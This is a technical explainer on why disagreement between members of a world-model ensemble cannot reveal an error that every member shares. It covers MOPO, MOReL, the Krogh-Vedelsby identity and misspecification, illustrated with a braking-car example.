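# Errors shared by every member of a model ensemble

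## What is a model ensemble, and why is disagreement read as a warning?

A model ensemble is a set of models of the same system that are used together. In planning and in reinforcement learning (machine learning in which a program learns to act from rewards), the members are usually world models, which predict what will follow from an action. Engineers use several because a program that searches for good plans with a single model tends to find plans that look good only because the model is wrong. When two members predict different outcomes for the same action, at least one must be wrong, so many methods steer plans away from actions on which the members disagree. An error that every member makes produces no such disagreement.

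### Planning inside a learned model

For a car that has to stop before a line, the state consists of its speed, its distance from the line and perhaps a reading of the road surface, and the action is a brake pressure. A world model takes the current state and a brake pressure and returns the state a tenth of a second later. Engineers can write such a model by hand from physics, in which case it is a simulator, or fit a neural network to logs of past braking. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), writes the model in general notation as a probability distribution $p_\theta(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t)$, which assigns a probability to each next state, observation and reward, given the state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$. The reward is a number that scores each step. For the car, it might subtract a little for lost time and a lot for crossing the line.

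A rollout is a sequence of predicted states made by feeding the model its own output. The program applies a first action to the present state, applies a second action to the predicted state, and continues until the simulated car has stopped. It adds up the rewards to score the whole sequence of actions.

The planner searches for an action sequence with a high score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) describes one such planner, PETS, which samples many action sequences, scores each in the model and shifts the sampling towards the ones that scored well. It executes only the first action of the best sequence, then searches again from the real state that results. Other planners use imagined rollouts to train a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state. The difference matters little here, since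 both kinds optimize against the model's predictions.

### How a small model error becomes a large loss

Suppose the car travels at 20 m/s and its brakes can slow it by 8 m/s², so it needs $v^2/2a = 25$ metres to stop. The learned model overestimates the braking by 5 per cent, at 8.4 m/s², so the simulated car stops in 23.8 metres. This error is harmless for most ways of driving. A driver who starts braking 35 metres before the line stops short of it whichever figure is right. But a planner that loses reward for every wasted second will look for the latest braking point that still works in the model, which is 23.8 metres before the line. If the real car brakes there, it crosses the line at about 4.4 m/s, or 16 km/h. The planner's search has led it to a plan for which the 5 per cent error makes the difference between a stop and a collision.

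Errors also build up along a rollout, because each predicted state is the input to the next prediction. In the braking example, a single step is wrong by 0.04 m/s, but after 24 steps the predicted speed is off by almost 1 m/s.

Searching many candidates introduces a bias even when the model has no systematic error. For example, a thousand braking profiles might each stop the real car in exactly 25 metres, while the model's errors in predicting those distances are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of half a metre. The prediction for a randomly chosen profile is right on average. But the shortest predicted distance will be about 1.6 metres too short on average, because the lowest of a thousand normal draws is, on average, about 3.2 standard deviations below the mean. The gap grows with the number of candidates.

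A learned model's errors are also unevenly spread, and the planner tends to move towards regions where the model is inaccurate. Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, trained neural-network models and policies for simulated robots and found that the policies tended to exploit regions with little training data. They explained that supervised learning can be expected to make a model accurate only for states that resemble its training data, whereas policy optimization changes which states come up and favours those where the model's errors make the policy look better. Standard methods against overfitting, such as regularization and cross-validation, were therefore not enough. Stopping early, when the policy no longer improved in the model, helped only in part, because the check used the same model and so had the same errors. Choosing a plan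 that does better than another in the model but worse in reality is usually called model exploitation.

The problem is worst in offline reinforcement learning, where the program must learn from a fixed log and cannot try anything out. If a car tests its late braking once on an empty track, it records the overshoot, and the next model can learn from it. As Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) point out in *MOPO*, a program in the offline setting gets no further data to correct the mistake.

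### Several models from one set of data

The standard way to build an ensemble of neural networks is to train one architecture on one dataset several times, with different random starting weights and a different random order of the data each time. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) uses five networks by default. This randomness is enough to make the members differ, because training a neural network can end in many different solutions.

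An older method is the bootstrap, which gives each member its own dataset, drawn with replacement from the original until it is the same size. Each resample contains only about 63 per cent of the distinct data points, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bootstrapping made their ensembles worse. Chua and colleagues nevertheless used it for PETS, also with five members.

Training pulls near-copies of one network to the same answer where data are plentiful, but where data are missing, each network extrapolates in a way that depends on chance details of its own training, so their predictions can differ. Suppose the car's logs hold thousands of gentle stops on dry roads and a handful of emergency stops in the rain. For a gentle stop on a dry road, the five members might predict decelerations of 2.9, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.1 m/s². For an emergency stop in the rain, they might predict 4.1,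 5.0, 6.2, 7.4 and 8.3 m/s². The standard deviation of the predictions is about 0.06 in the dry and 1.5 in the rain, and the largest difference between any two members is 0.2 in the dry and 4.2 in the rain. Both are common measures of disagreement, and both are much larger for the emergency stop, where the model has little data.

Disagreement is a measure of ignorance about the system, which researchers call epistemic uncertainty and which more data would remove. Chance in the system itself, such as loose gravel under one wheel, is aleatoric uncertainty, and no amount of data removes it. To keep the two apart, each member in most of these methods outputs a variance $\sigma_m^2$ alongside its mean prediction $\mu_m$. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues combine $M$ members into one prediction with mean $\mu_* = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mu_m$ and variance

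$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \left(\sigma_m^2 + \mu_m^2\right) - \mu_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \left(\mu_m - \mu_*\right)^2 .$$

The average of the $\sigma_m^2$ is the noise that the members predict. The last sum is the disagreement, which is zero when all members predict the same mean, even if that mean is wrong.

### Averaging the members or drawing one at random

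The simplest use of an ensemble is to average its predictions. When the members err in different directions, their errors partly cancel. But the average doesn't show how much the predictions differed. For the emergency stop in the rain, the planner would receive only a deceleration of 6.2 m/s² and plan as though that figure were certain.

PETS accounts for the spread in the members' predictions by drawing members at random. It simulates 20 copies of the present state, and each copy follows a randomly drawn member, which is either kept for the whole rollout or redrawn at every step. The score of an action sequence is the average reward over the copies. In the rain, some simulated cars stop in time and others slide across the line, and the large penalty for crossing pulls the average down. The score has no separate term for disagreement, so differences between members don't lower it unless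 they affect the reward.

On a simulated running robot, PETS matched the performance of good methods that learn without a model, while using 8 times fewer samples than one of them and 125 times fewer than another. The ensemble accounts for only part of this result. When Chua and colleagues compared types of model, an ensemble of networks with variance outputs ranked first overall, but a single network with a variance output ranked second, ahead of an ensemble without variance outputs.

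Kurutach and colleagues also draw a member at random for every imagined step. After every five policy updates, they check the share of members in which the policy's performance has improved. If that share falls below 70 per cent and does not soon recover, they stop training on the current models and go back to collecting real data.

### Penalising disagreement

A more direct approach is to charge the planner for uncertainty. Yu and colleagues introduced the form that most later work follows, in an algorithm with the name MOPO (model-based offline policy optimization). It replaces the predicted reward $\hat r$ by

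$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a),$$

where $u(s,a)$ estimates how wrong the model may be for that state and action, and $\lambda$ sets the price of a unit of uncertainty. With disagreement as $u$, this is a disagreement penalty. The planner then maximises the sum of $\tilde r$ along the rollout, with later steps counting for somewhat less.

The value of $\lambda$ sets how cautious the planner is. Suppose a late, hard stop in the rain has a predicted reward of 10 and a disagreement of 1.5, while an early, gentle stop has a predicted reward of 8 and a disagreement of 0.06. The late stop scores higher at $\lambda = 1$ (8.5 to 7.9) but lower at $\lambda = 2$ (7.0 to 7.9). Yu and colleagues leave $\lambda$ to the user and advise a larger value where $u$ understates the true error, but a user with only a fixed log can't directly check where that happens.

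MOPO first trains the ensemble on the log. It then starts short rollouts from logged states, gives each imagined step the penalised reward, and trains a policy on logged and imagined steps together. The penalty lowers the reward for uncertain steps but doesn't forbid them, so the policy may take a few and return to familiar states if the gain outweighs the penalty. In the accompanying theory, the penalised return is a lower bound on the real return, provided that $u$ is never smaller than the true model error.

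In MOPO's practical algorithm, $u$ is the largest standard deviation that any single member predicts, $\max_i \|\Sigma^i(s,a)\|_F$, not the spread between the members' predictions. The penalty would therefore stay small if five members predicted very different means but each predicted a small variance. MOPO introduced the penalised reward, but its own penalty does not measure disagreement in the strict sense.

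With its penalty, MOPO had a higher average score than the same kind of algorithm without one on eleven of twelve offline datasets from simulated robots, although several of the gaps were within the variation between training runs. On the twelfth it did much worse, scoring 23.7 against 56.0 on a scale where an expert scores 100.

### The stop state

In the same year Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, turned disagreement into a hard limit. They train four networks $f_1, \dots, f_4$ that differ in their starting weights and in the order of the data, and compute the largest pairwise difference

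$$\mathrm{disc}(s,a) = \max_{i,j} \left\| f_i(s,a) - f_j(s,a) \right\|_2 .$$

If this disagreement exceeds a threshold, the state and action count as unknown, and the rollout jumps to an artificial state, HALT, which it can never leave and which gives a large negative reward $-\kappa$ at every step. Otherwise the rollout continues as the learned model predicts. With a threshold of 1 m/s², the car could plan gentle stops as before, but every simulated emergency stop in the rain would end in HALT. A high predicted reward for the step could not prevent this, though it can outweigh a soft penalty.

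Kidambi and colleagues compared this with a planner that used a learned model without a safeguard. The unprotected planner did fairly well at first, but on three of the four simulated robots its real performance could drop quickly after a few hundred policy updates, while it kept pursuing the gains its model predicted. With the stop state, real performance rose almost steadily, and a policy's value in the pessimistic model was never far above its value in the real environment (itself a simulator in these tests). This is good evidence that disagreement detected the errors that mattered on those tasks.

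Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, note that the theory behind both methods requires the distance between the learned and the true dynamics. This distance can't be computed without access to the true dynamics, so both methods substitute a quantity computed from the ensemble members alone. Lu and colleagues compare these substitutes with the ensemble standard deviation $\sigma_*$, which they found surprisingly little used in offline work.

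Both designs remain in use. In *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe penalising an ensemble's predicted uncertainty as a common way to guard an offline planner, but they think it too pessimistic and sample members instead. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) writes out MOPO's penalised reward among its methods. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that its method of cutting rollouts short is equivalent to a MOReL-style stop state with a reward of zero instead of the large negative one.

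Domain randomization is the counterpart of a model ensemble for engineers who plan in a hand-written simulator. They run many copies of the simulator with randomly drawn settings, such as road friction or brake delay, and look for a policy that works across them. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) randomized the images from which a robot learned to locate objects, in the hope that with enough variety the real world might look like one more variation.

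All five members could share the earlier model's error of overrating the brakes by 5 per cent. If every log came from cars with new brake pads and this car's pads are worn, each member might learn a deceleration of 8.4 m/s² when the true value is 8. Their disagreement would be close to zero, so the penalty would almost disappear and no rollout would reach HALT. If a planner drew members at random, every simulated car would stop in time, but the real car would cross the line at 16 km/h.

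## Why can disagreement not show an error that every member makes?

Every measure of disagreement is calculated only from the members' predictions. If all the predictions shift by the same amount in the same direction, the gaps between them don't change, so the disagreement doesn't either. The five members that overrated the worn brakes by 5 per cent could have overrated them by 20 per cent and agreed just as closely.

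### The shared and the individual part of an error

Let $M$ members predict $f_1, \dots, f_M$ for the same state and action. Their average is $\bar f$ and the true value is $y$. Adding and subtracting $\bar f$ splits each member's error into two parts:

$$f_i - y = \underbrace{(\bar f - y)}_{b} + \underbrace{(f_i - \bar f)}_{d_i}.$$

The shared error $b$ is the same for every member. The individual error $d_i$ is what remains of member $i$'s error without it, and the $d_i$ average to zero because $\bar f$ is the average of the $f_i$. The difference between two members is

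$$f_i - f_j = (b + d_i) - (b + d_j) = d_i - d_j,$$

so $b$ cancels. The standard deviation of the predictions and the largest pairwise difference depend only on such differences, and neither contains any trace of $b$.

Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s on a wet road needs 50 metres to stop, and five members predict 38, 40, 40, 41 and 41 metres. The average is 40, so the shared error is −10 metres, and the individual errors, measured from the average, are −2, 0, 0, 1 and 1. Even the highest prediction is 9 metres too short. If a planner adds a metre to it and brakes 42 metres before the line, the car crosses the line at 8 m/s, or 29 km/h.

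### The identity of Krogh and Vedelsby

Krogh and Vedelsby (1995), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived an exact relation between the spread of an ensemble and its error. Squaring one member's error gives

$$(f_i - y)^2 = b^2 + 2b\,d_i + d_i^2 .$$

Averaging over the members gives

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_i (f_i - y)^2 = b^2 + 2b \cdot \frac{1}{M}\sum_i d_i + \frac{1}{M}\sum_i d_i^2 .$$

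The middle term vanishes because the $d_i$ average to zero. Writing $b$ and $d_i$ out again and rearranging gives

$$(\bar f - y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i (f_i - y)^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_i (f_i - \bar f)^2 .$$

The squared error of the members' average prediction equals the average of their squared errors minus the spread of their predictions. The same holds for a weighted average if the weights are positive and sum to one.

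In the braking example, the members' squared errors are 144, 100, 100, 81 and 81, which average 101.2. The squared differences between each prediction and the members' average prediction are 4, 0, 0, 1 and 1, which average 1.2. The gap between these two averages is 100, the square of the 10 metres by which the average prediction is wrong. The members therefore disagree by about 1.1 metres (the square root of 1.2), while their average is wrong by 10 metres. If the true stopping distance were 40 metres, the same five predictions would disagree just as much, but their average would be exactly right.

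Penalizing disagreement more heavily doesn't solve this. A planner would have to add about nine standard deviations to the predicted distance to cover the missing 10 metres. If the members had the same wrong average but half the standard deviation, the planner would have to add eighteen.

An engineer can compute the spread without knowing $y$, and so can measure disagreement on inputs for which nobody has recorded the true answer. Krogh and Vedelsby present this as the spread's main attraction. A planner needs such a measure because an imagined stop has no recorded outcome. But because the spread doesn't use $y$, it cannot measure $b$. Krogh and Vedelsby noted that a strongly biased ensemble will show little disagreement even on inputs outside its training set, because its networks have learned very similar functions.

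Their own tests show that disagreement can still be useful. They trained five small networks to reproduce a square wave and found that disagreement correlated strongly, though imperfectly, with error. In a second test they added training examples one at a time, each time choosing the input with the most disagreement from 800 random candidates. These ensembles were significantly more accurate than ensembles trained on randomly chosen examples. In this task, errors that the networks did not share evidently made up enough of the total error for disagreement to guide the choice of examples.

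The identity in this form holds only for squared error and a plain or weighted average. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, complain that people often wrongly cite it as the reason all ensembles work, and they derive counterparts for other measures of error. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) still uses the identity in its original case, for a group of AI forecasters that answer yes-or-no questions with probabilities. Changing the measure of error doesn't make disagreement reveal a shared error. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, use a version for any strictly convex loss, a class that includes squared error and the usual loss for classifiers. Their diversity term is zero whenever all members make the same prediction, whether it is right or wrong.

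### Why more members don't remove it

How far the members' errors cancel in the average depends on how strongly those errors are correlated. Suppose that each member's error has mean zero and variance $s^2$ over many repetitions, and that any two members' errors have correlation $r$. The sum of $M$ such errors has variance $Ms^2 + M(M-1)rs^2$, where the first part comes from the members singly and the second from the pairs. Dividing by $M^2$ gives the variance of the average:

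$$s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{M}\right).$$

Lindenberg, Nordqvist and Lindahl (2020), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Ensembles*, state the same formula for the prediction errors of several models. If the errors are independent, averaging five members cuts the error variance to a fifth. If their correlation is $r = 0.6$, averaging five members cuts it only to $0.68\,s^2$ and averaging a hundred to $0.604\,s^2$. It stays above $0.6\,s^2$ however many members are added.

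The formula also gives the number of independent models that would do as well as the ensemble. At $r = 0.6$, five members do about as well as 1.5 independent ones, and an unlimited number are equivalent to fewer than 1.7. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, analysed dependent information sources in general and found that the upper limit on this number tends to be very low.

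The average of the members' errors is the shared error $b$, so the formula also gives the expected size of $b^2$. By the identity of Krogh and Vedelsby, the expected spread is whatever remains of $s^2$. For five members, in units of $s^2$, the two quantities are:

| Correlation $r$ | Expected squared error of the average | Expected spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 0.985 | 0.988 | 0.012 |
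| 1 | 1 | 0 |

With independent errors, the disagreement is typically about twice the error of the average, so it is a cautious estimate of that error. At $r = 0.6$ it is about two thirds of the error, and at $r = 0.985$, as in the braking example, about a ninth. An engineer would need to know $r$ to estimate the error from the disagreement.

A single ensemble doesn't reveal an error that all its members share. The textbook chapter *Random Forests* makes this point about ensembles of decision trees, each grown on a resampled copy of the data. It warns against confusing $r$, the correlation between two trees across many freshly collected training sets, with the correlation between the trees in one finished forest. Once the training set is fixed, the trees differ only because of independent random draws, and the error that this dataset causes in all of them is a constant offset.

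The size of $r$ depends on the method. The chapter gives 0.05 or less as typical for trees grown on resampled data, but about 0.5 for simple averages taken over resampled data. If an engineer resamples a log of 100 stopping distances a thousand times and averages the thousand means, the result is almost exactly the mean of the original log, so it keeps whatever error that mean had.

The formula also leaves out any bias of the method, because it assumes that the errors average to zero over repeated training sets. As the chapter notes, an average of trees has the same bias as a single tree. The limit $rs^2$ therefore covers only the errors due to chance variation in the training set, and the square of any bias must be added to it. O’Connell (2026), in *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures*, derives an exact variance formula for forests that includes a term for the dependence between trees.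 This term remains even with infinitely many trees.

### Noise in the world

On a real road, the same car braking at the same point won't always stop in the same place. Suppose its stopping distances have a mean of 50 metres and a standard deviation of 3. A perfect model would predict 50 metres, so on a run that ends at 53, every member of an ensemble of perfect models would be 3 metres short. From that run alone, this looks like a shared error. So when outcomes are random, $y$ in the definition of the shared error has to be the mean outcome. Averaging over repeated runs helps distinguish random variation from a shared error. Over nine runs, the standard deviation of the average stopping distance falls to 1 metre, while a shared error of 10 metres does not shrink.

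A network that predicts its own noise can include systematic error in its noise estimate. It learns its variance from the gaps between its predictions and the recorded outcomes, and a systematic error widens those gaps just as noise does. If the log held many wet stops but the members still predicted 40 metres for them, the best-fitting variance would be $3^2 + 10^2 = 109$. Each member would then predict noise with a standard deviation of more than 10 metres, while the disagreement between members stayed small.

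In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) show this with an ensemble they trained on a one-dimensional curve. The curve oscillates quickly on the left, where there is almost no noise, and is simple but noisy on the right. On the left, regularization kept the networks from following the curve. The ensemble's noise estimate was too high and its disagreement stayed low, although the predictions were plainly wrong. They found the same pattern on a real dataset.

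A penalty based on predicted variance, like MOPO's, has one advantage over a penalty based on the members' spread, because it can respond to a shared error that shows up in the training log. But if the log contains no wet stops, the members have no gaps between prediction and outcome to learn from, so their predicted variance for a wet stop is an extrapolation, like their other predictions for it.

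### A correct member that the others outvote

Sometimes most members are wrong and one is right. Suppose the true distance is again 50 metres, and the members predict 50, 40, 40, 40 and 40. The average is 42, so $b$ is −8 metres, and the correct member has an individual error of +8 that cancels it exactly. The plan based on the average is nearly as bad as before. But the standard deviation is now 4 metres and the largest pairwise difference is 10, so a disagreement penalty or a stop state can respond.

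With one correct member among a hundred, the standard deviation falls to about 1 metre, slightly less than in the example where all five members were wrong. The largest pairwise difference, which MOReL uses, is still 10 metres. A planner that uses the standard deviation can therefore miss a single outlying member that MOReL's measure would detect.

Neither measure shows which members are correct. If the true distance were 40 metres, the same five predictions would come from four correct members and one that was too cautious.

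### What disagreement does measure

Disagreement among networks trained on one dataset measures how much the prediction depends on the randomness of training, but not how much it would change with a different dataset of the same kind. Jiménez and colleagues estimated this second effect by training networks on 20 independently drawn datasets, with ten random starts for each. The variation across all these networks was larger than the disagreement in an ordinary ensemble of ten, and the other uncertainty methods they tried also underestimated it. They advise users to treat such uncertainty estimates as lower bounds.

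It is less clear how much uncertainty an ensemble's disagreement misses in practice. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) also traces this disagreement to training randomness alone, but finds that training randomness appears to contribute more to the uncertainty than variation between datasets does, and explains the method's success this way. Neither component includes a bias that would recur with every new dataset.

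*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) studies simplified neural networks in which only the last layer is trained and which have more adjustable weights than there are data points. It proves that, under mild conditions, the average of infinitely many such networks equals the prediction of a single, infinitely wide network trained on the same data. The variance among the members is then the expected squared gap between one member's prediction and the wide network's, so it measures how far the prediction would move if the model were made much larger. If all the logs came from cars with new brake pads, a larger network would learn the same wrong deceleration, and the gap would be small. The proof covers the simplified networks, but experiments with ordinary ones showed a similar but less sharp pattern.

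Small disagreement can also be a sign of good models. Abe and colleagues compared more than a thousand ensembles of classifiers and found that more powerful networks often disagreed less and made better ensembles. An engineer who sees five predictions within 3 metres of one another can't tell from their agreement alone whether the models are accurate or all make the same mistake.

Disagreement between members sets a minimum on their error. If two members predict 38 and 41 metres, at least one of them is wrong by 1.5 metres or more, half the difference between them, whatever the true distance is. Krogh and Vedelsby's identity extends this to the whole ensemble: the average squared error of the members is never smaller than the variance of their predictions. Agreement sets no maximum, since five identical predictions are compatible with any stopping distance. Inferring accuracy from agreement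 requires a further assumption about how the members relate to the truth, usually realizability, which holds that the true dynamics are among the models the ensemble could represent.

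## When does disagreement bound the true error?

Disagreement between models bounds their error only if realizability holds (statisticians call its failure misspecification) and the ensemble spans the whole range of models that fit the data. The second condition is easy to overlook because five trained networks look like a sample of all the models that fit the data.

### The argument from surviving models

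Let $\mathcal F$ be a class of models, and let the version space $\mathcal V$ contain every model in $\mathcal F$ that is consistent with the data so far. If the true model $f^*$ belongs to $\mathcal F$, the data can't rule it out, because it produced them. So $f^*$ is in $\mathcal V$. The error of any other surviving model $f$ is then a distance between two members of $\mathcal V$, and it can't exceed the largest such distance:

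$$|f(x) - f^*(x)| \le w(x) = \max_{g,h \in \mathcal V} |g(x) - h(x)| .$$

Suppose an engineer assumes that a car's stopping distance from speed $v$ is $cv^2$ for some unknown $c$. She measures a stop from 10 m/s at 6.4 metres, accurate to within half a metre, so $c$ lies between 0.059 and 0.069. For a stop from 20 m/s, the models that fit this measurement predict between 23.6 and 27.6 metres. The true distance, 25 metres, is in that range, so each model is wrong by at most 4 metres. A planner that brakes 27.6 metres before the line will stop the car in time.

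The noise in most data has no hard limit, so a model can be more or less consistent with the data. The usual solution is to keep every model that fits almost as well as the best one, with enough tolerance to include the true model with high probability.

Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, build a planning method on this argument. They fit the most likely model $\hat P$ to the log and keep every model in the class $\mathcal M$ that stays close to it on the logged states and actions:

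$$\mathcal M_D = \left\{ P \in \mathcal M : \mathbb E_D\!\left[\mathrm{TV}(\hat P, P)^2\right] \le \xi \right\} .$$

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models assign to the same event. The method then chooses the policy $\hat\pi$ whose lowest value across the remaining models is highest.

The proof takes two steps. Write $V(\pi)$ for the real value of a policy and $\hat V(\pi)$ for its value in the worst surviving model. If the true dynamics $P^*$ survive, $\hat V(\pi) \le V(\pi)$ for every policy. And because $\hat\pi$ maximises $\hat V$, any other policy $\pi^*$ satisfies $\hat V(\pi^*) \le \hat V(\hat\pi) \le V(\hat\pi)$. Hence

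$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) \le V(\pi^*) - \hat V(\pi^*) ,$$

so the planner loses at most the amount by which pessimism undervalues $\pi^*$. For a finite class that contains $P^*$, Uehara and Sun's theorem limits this loss, with probability $1-\delta$, to

$$\frac{c_3}{(1-\gamma)^2} \sqrt{\frac{C \ln(c_2 |\mathcal M| / \delta)}{n}} .$$

Here $n$ is the number of logged steps, $\gamma$ is the discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and $c_2$ and $c_3$ are constants. The coefficient $C$ is the largest ratio, across the models, of a model's squared error on the states and actions that $\pi^*$ would produce to its squared error on the log. If some model fits the log perfectly but is wrong about emergency stops, $C$ is infinite for a policy that uses them. The theorem then does not guarantee that the planner will do as well as that policy. But $\hat V$ is still a lower bound on the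 real value, because this half of the argument requires only that $P^*$ has not been ruled out.

The bound depends on the logarithm of the class size. Going from a thousand candidate models to a million doubles $\ln|\mathcal M|$ and raises the bound by only about 40 per cent, so a larger class can make realizability more plausible while loosening the bound fairly little. If there are finitely many states and actions, the class can even contain every possible table of transition probabilities. Any dynamics that depend only on the recorded state and action are then realizable, but the bound grows in proportion to the number of states, which is already 10,000 for the car with 100 speeds and 100 distances.

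### When the class is wrong

Suppose the true stopping distance is $v^2/16$, but every member of the ensemble is a straight line, $d = p + qv$. The logged stops are spread evenly between 5 and 15 m/s, again with measurements accurate to half a metre. As the data grow, the least-squares line approaches $d = 1.25v - 5.73$. At 20 m/s it predicts 19.3 metres, but the car needs 25. A car that starts braking 19.3 metres before a stop line crosses it at 9.6 m/s, or 34 km/h.

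If each of the five members has its own random sample of 100 stops, the standard deviation of their predictions at 20 m/s is about 0.23 metres. With 10,000 stops each, it is 0.023 metres. The error is 5.7 metres in both cases, which is about 25 times the standard deviation with the smaller samples and about 250 times with the larger ones. If the model class had contained the true function, more data would have reduced both the error and the disagreement.

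An engineer could notice the problem by comparing the line with the log, since the line is about a metre too low at both ends of the logged range and half a metre too high in the middle. With enough stops, no straight line passes within half a metre of every measurement, so a version space with that limit becomes empty and exposes the misspecification. Uehara and Sun's version space can't become empty, because they define it by distance from the best-fitting model, which always belongs to it. An ordinary ensemble doesn't give this warning either, since training returns a network even when the model class is misspecified.

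A hidden variable may leave no trace in the log. Suppose the networks can represent any curve, but the log does not record rain, and the drivers braked hard only on dry roads. Every logged hard stop from 20 m/s took about 25 metres, so the members agree on 25 metres, predict little noise and fit the data well. In the rain, stopping from the same speed with the same brake pressure takes 50 metres. No model in the class is true, because none receives rain as an input, and more logs from the same drivers would only strengthen the agreement.

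### When the true model is in the class but not in the ensemble

The bound $w(x)$ is the largest difference between any two surviving models. Computing it requires searching the version space for that pair at each state and action. Training a few networks does not perform this search, so the largest difference among them can be much smaller than $w(x)$.

For example, let the class be $d = \alpha v + \beta v^2$ with neither coefficient negative, which includes the true curve ($\alpha = 0$, $\beta = 1/16$). All logged stops start at 10 m/s and take 6.25 metres, to within half a metre. The models that fit these logs predict stopping distances from 11.5 to 27 metres at 20 m/s. But if training penalises curvature, every member ends up with $\beta = 0$ and predicts about 12.5 metres, whatever its random starting weights. The version space includes a model that predicts the true distance of 25 metres,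 but the ensemble samples only models near the low end of the range. A car that relies on the ensemble and brakes 12.5 metres before the line crosses it at 14 m/s, or 51 km/h.

Jiménez and colleagues call the two failures approximation error and estimation bias. Approximation error is the distance from the truth to the best model in the class. Estimation bias is the systematic gap between that best model and what training produces on average. Because large neural networks can approximate almost any function, Jiménez and colleagues expect approximation error to vanish for these networks and argue that estimation bias deserves more attention. Estimation bias comes from finite data and from the regularization that finite data makes necessary. Computing either error requires knowing the truth, so they conclude that epistemic uncertainty can't be fully estimated.

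Even if the models were an unbiased sample, the truth would often lie outside the range of their predictions. Suppose the true prediction and the $M$ members' predictions are independent draws from one continuous distribution. Each of the $M+1$ values is then equally likely to be the highest or the lowest, so the truth lies outside the members' range with probability $2/(M+1)$. This is one in three for five members and two in five for the four in MOReL, and reducing it to 1 per cent would take 199 members. Whenever the truth lies outside the range, at least one member's error exceeds the largest pairwise difference.

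### The guarantee in MOPO

MOPO and MOReL both prove that the planner's pessimistic value is, exactly or approximately, a lower bound on the real value, but neither proof is based on ensemble disagreement.

Yu and colleagues begin with an exact formula for the difference between a policy's return in the model and its real return. The difference is the discounted sum of the gaps at each step of the imagined rollout, where each gap is the real value of continuing from the predicted next state minus that of continuing from the true next state. The gaps are unknown, so Yu and colleagues replace each one with an upper bound, a constant $c$ times the distance between the predicted and true dynamics. If rewards never exceed $r_{\max}$ in size and the distance is total variation, $c = r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ is large enough.

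They then assume an *admissible error estimator*, a function $u$ that satisfies

$$d\big(\hat T(s,a), T(s,a)\big) \le u(s,a) \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } a,$$

where $\hat T$ is the learned dynamics and $T$ the true dynamics. With the penalty weight $\lambda = \gamma c$, the penalised return is never higher than the real return $\eta$, and the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$\eta(\hat\pi) \ge \max_\pi \left\{ \eta(\pi) - 2\lambda\, \epsilon_u(\pi) \right\} ,$$

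where $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ is the discounted sum of $u$ along the policy's imagined rollouts. Rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$ give $\lambda = 99$. An estimated error of 0.01 at one step then costs 0.99, nearly the whole reward of the best possible step.

The theorem assumes admissibility in place of realizability. An admissible $u$ has to cover the whole error, including any part that all members share. Yu and colleagues describe it as the output of an oracle. In its place they use the predicted standard deviation, which they say "lacks theoretical guarantees" but is accurate enough to perform well. One reason they give for this choice is that predicted variance can recover the system's true noise when the model is well specified, so that reason depends on realizability.

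*Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (2024) proves that a suitable confidence-based penalty can be an admissible estimator if the transition probabilities are linear in a set of features. This condition is again a realizability assumption, for a narrow class of models.

The theorem implies that the learned policy should do about as well as the behaviour in the log, where the model ought to be accurate. But on the dataset where MOPO scored 23.7, a network trained simply to imitate the log scored 111.9. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* reports more generally that MOPO often fails to recover expert performance even when the log contains it. These results show that the guarantee doesn't carry over to the algorithm in use. They don't contradict the theorem, because neither the heuristic $u$ nor a hand-tuned $\lambda$ has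 to satisfy its assumptions.

### The guarantee in MOReL

For MOReL, Kidambi and colleagues assume an *unknown state-action detector*. It marks a state-action pair as known only if the total variation distance between learned and true dynamics "can be guaranteed" to be at most $\alpha$. It marks every other pair as unknown, so its only possible error is to mark a pair as unknown where the model is accurate.

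Their theorem then limits how far a policy's value in the pessimistic model can exceed its real value. If the starting states are known exactly and rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, the excess is at most

$$\frac{2\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, \alpha .$$

With $R = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, this comes to 198, while all possible returns lie between −100 and 100. For the excess to stay below 1, $\alpha$ would have to be about 0.00005. The theorem is therefore of little use unless the detector certifies very high accuracy.

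The implementation's disagreement threshold reverses the definition's caution, because it treats low disagreement as evidence of accuracy without any guarantee. Kidambi and colleagues expect $\alpha$ to approach zero as the dataset grows. It can't if the model class is misspecified, since even the best model in the class stays some distance from the truth. The networks' disagreement can still shrink, as it did for the straight lines.

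### What a Bayesian planner learns from a wrong class

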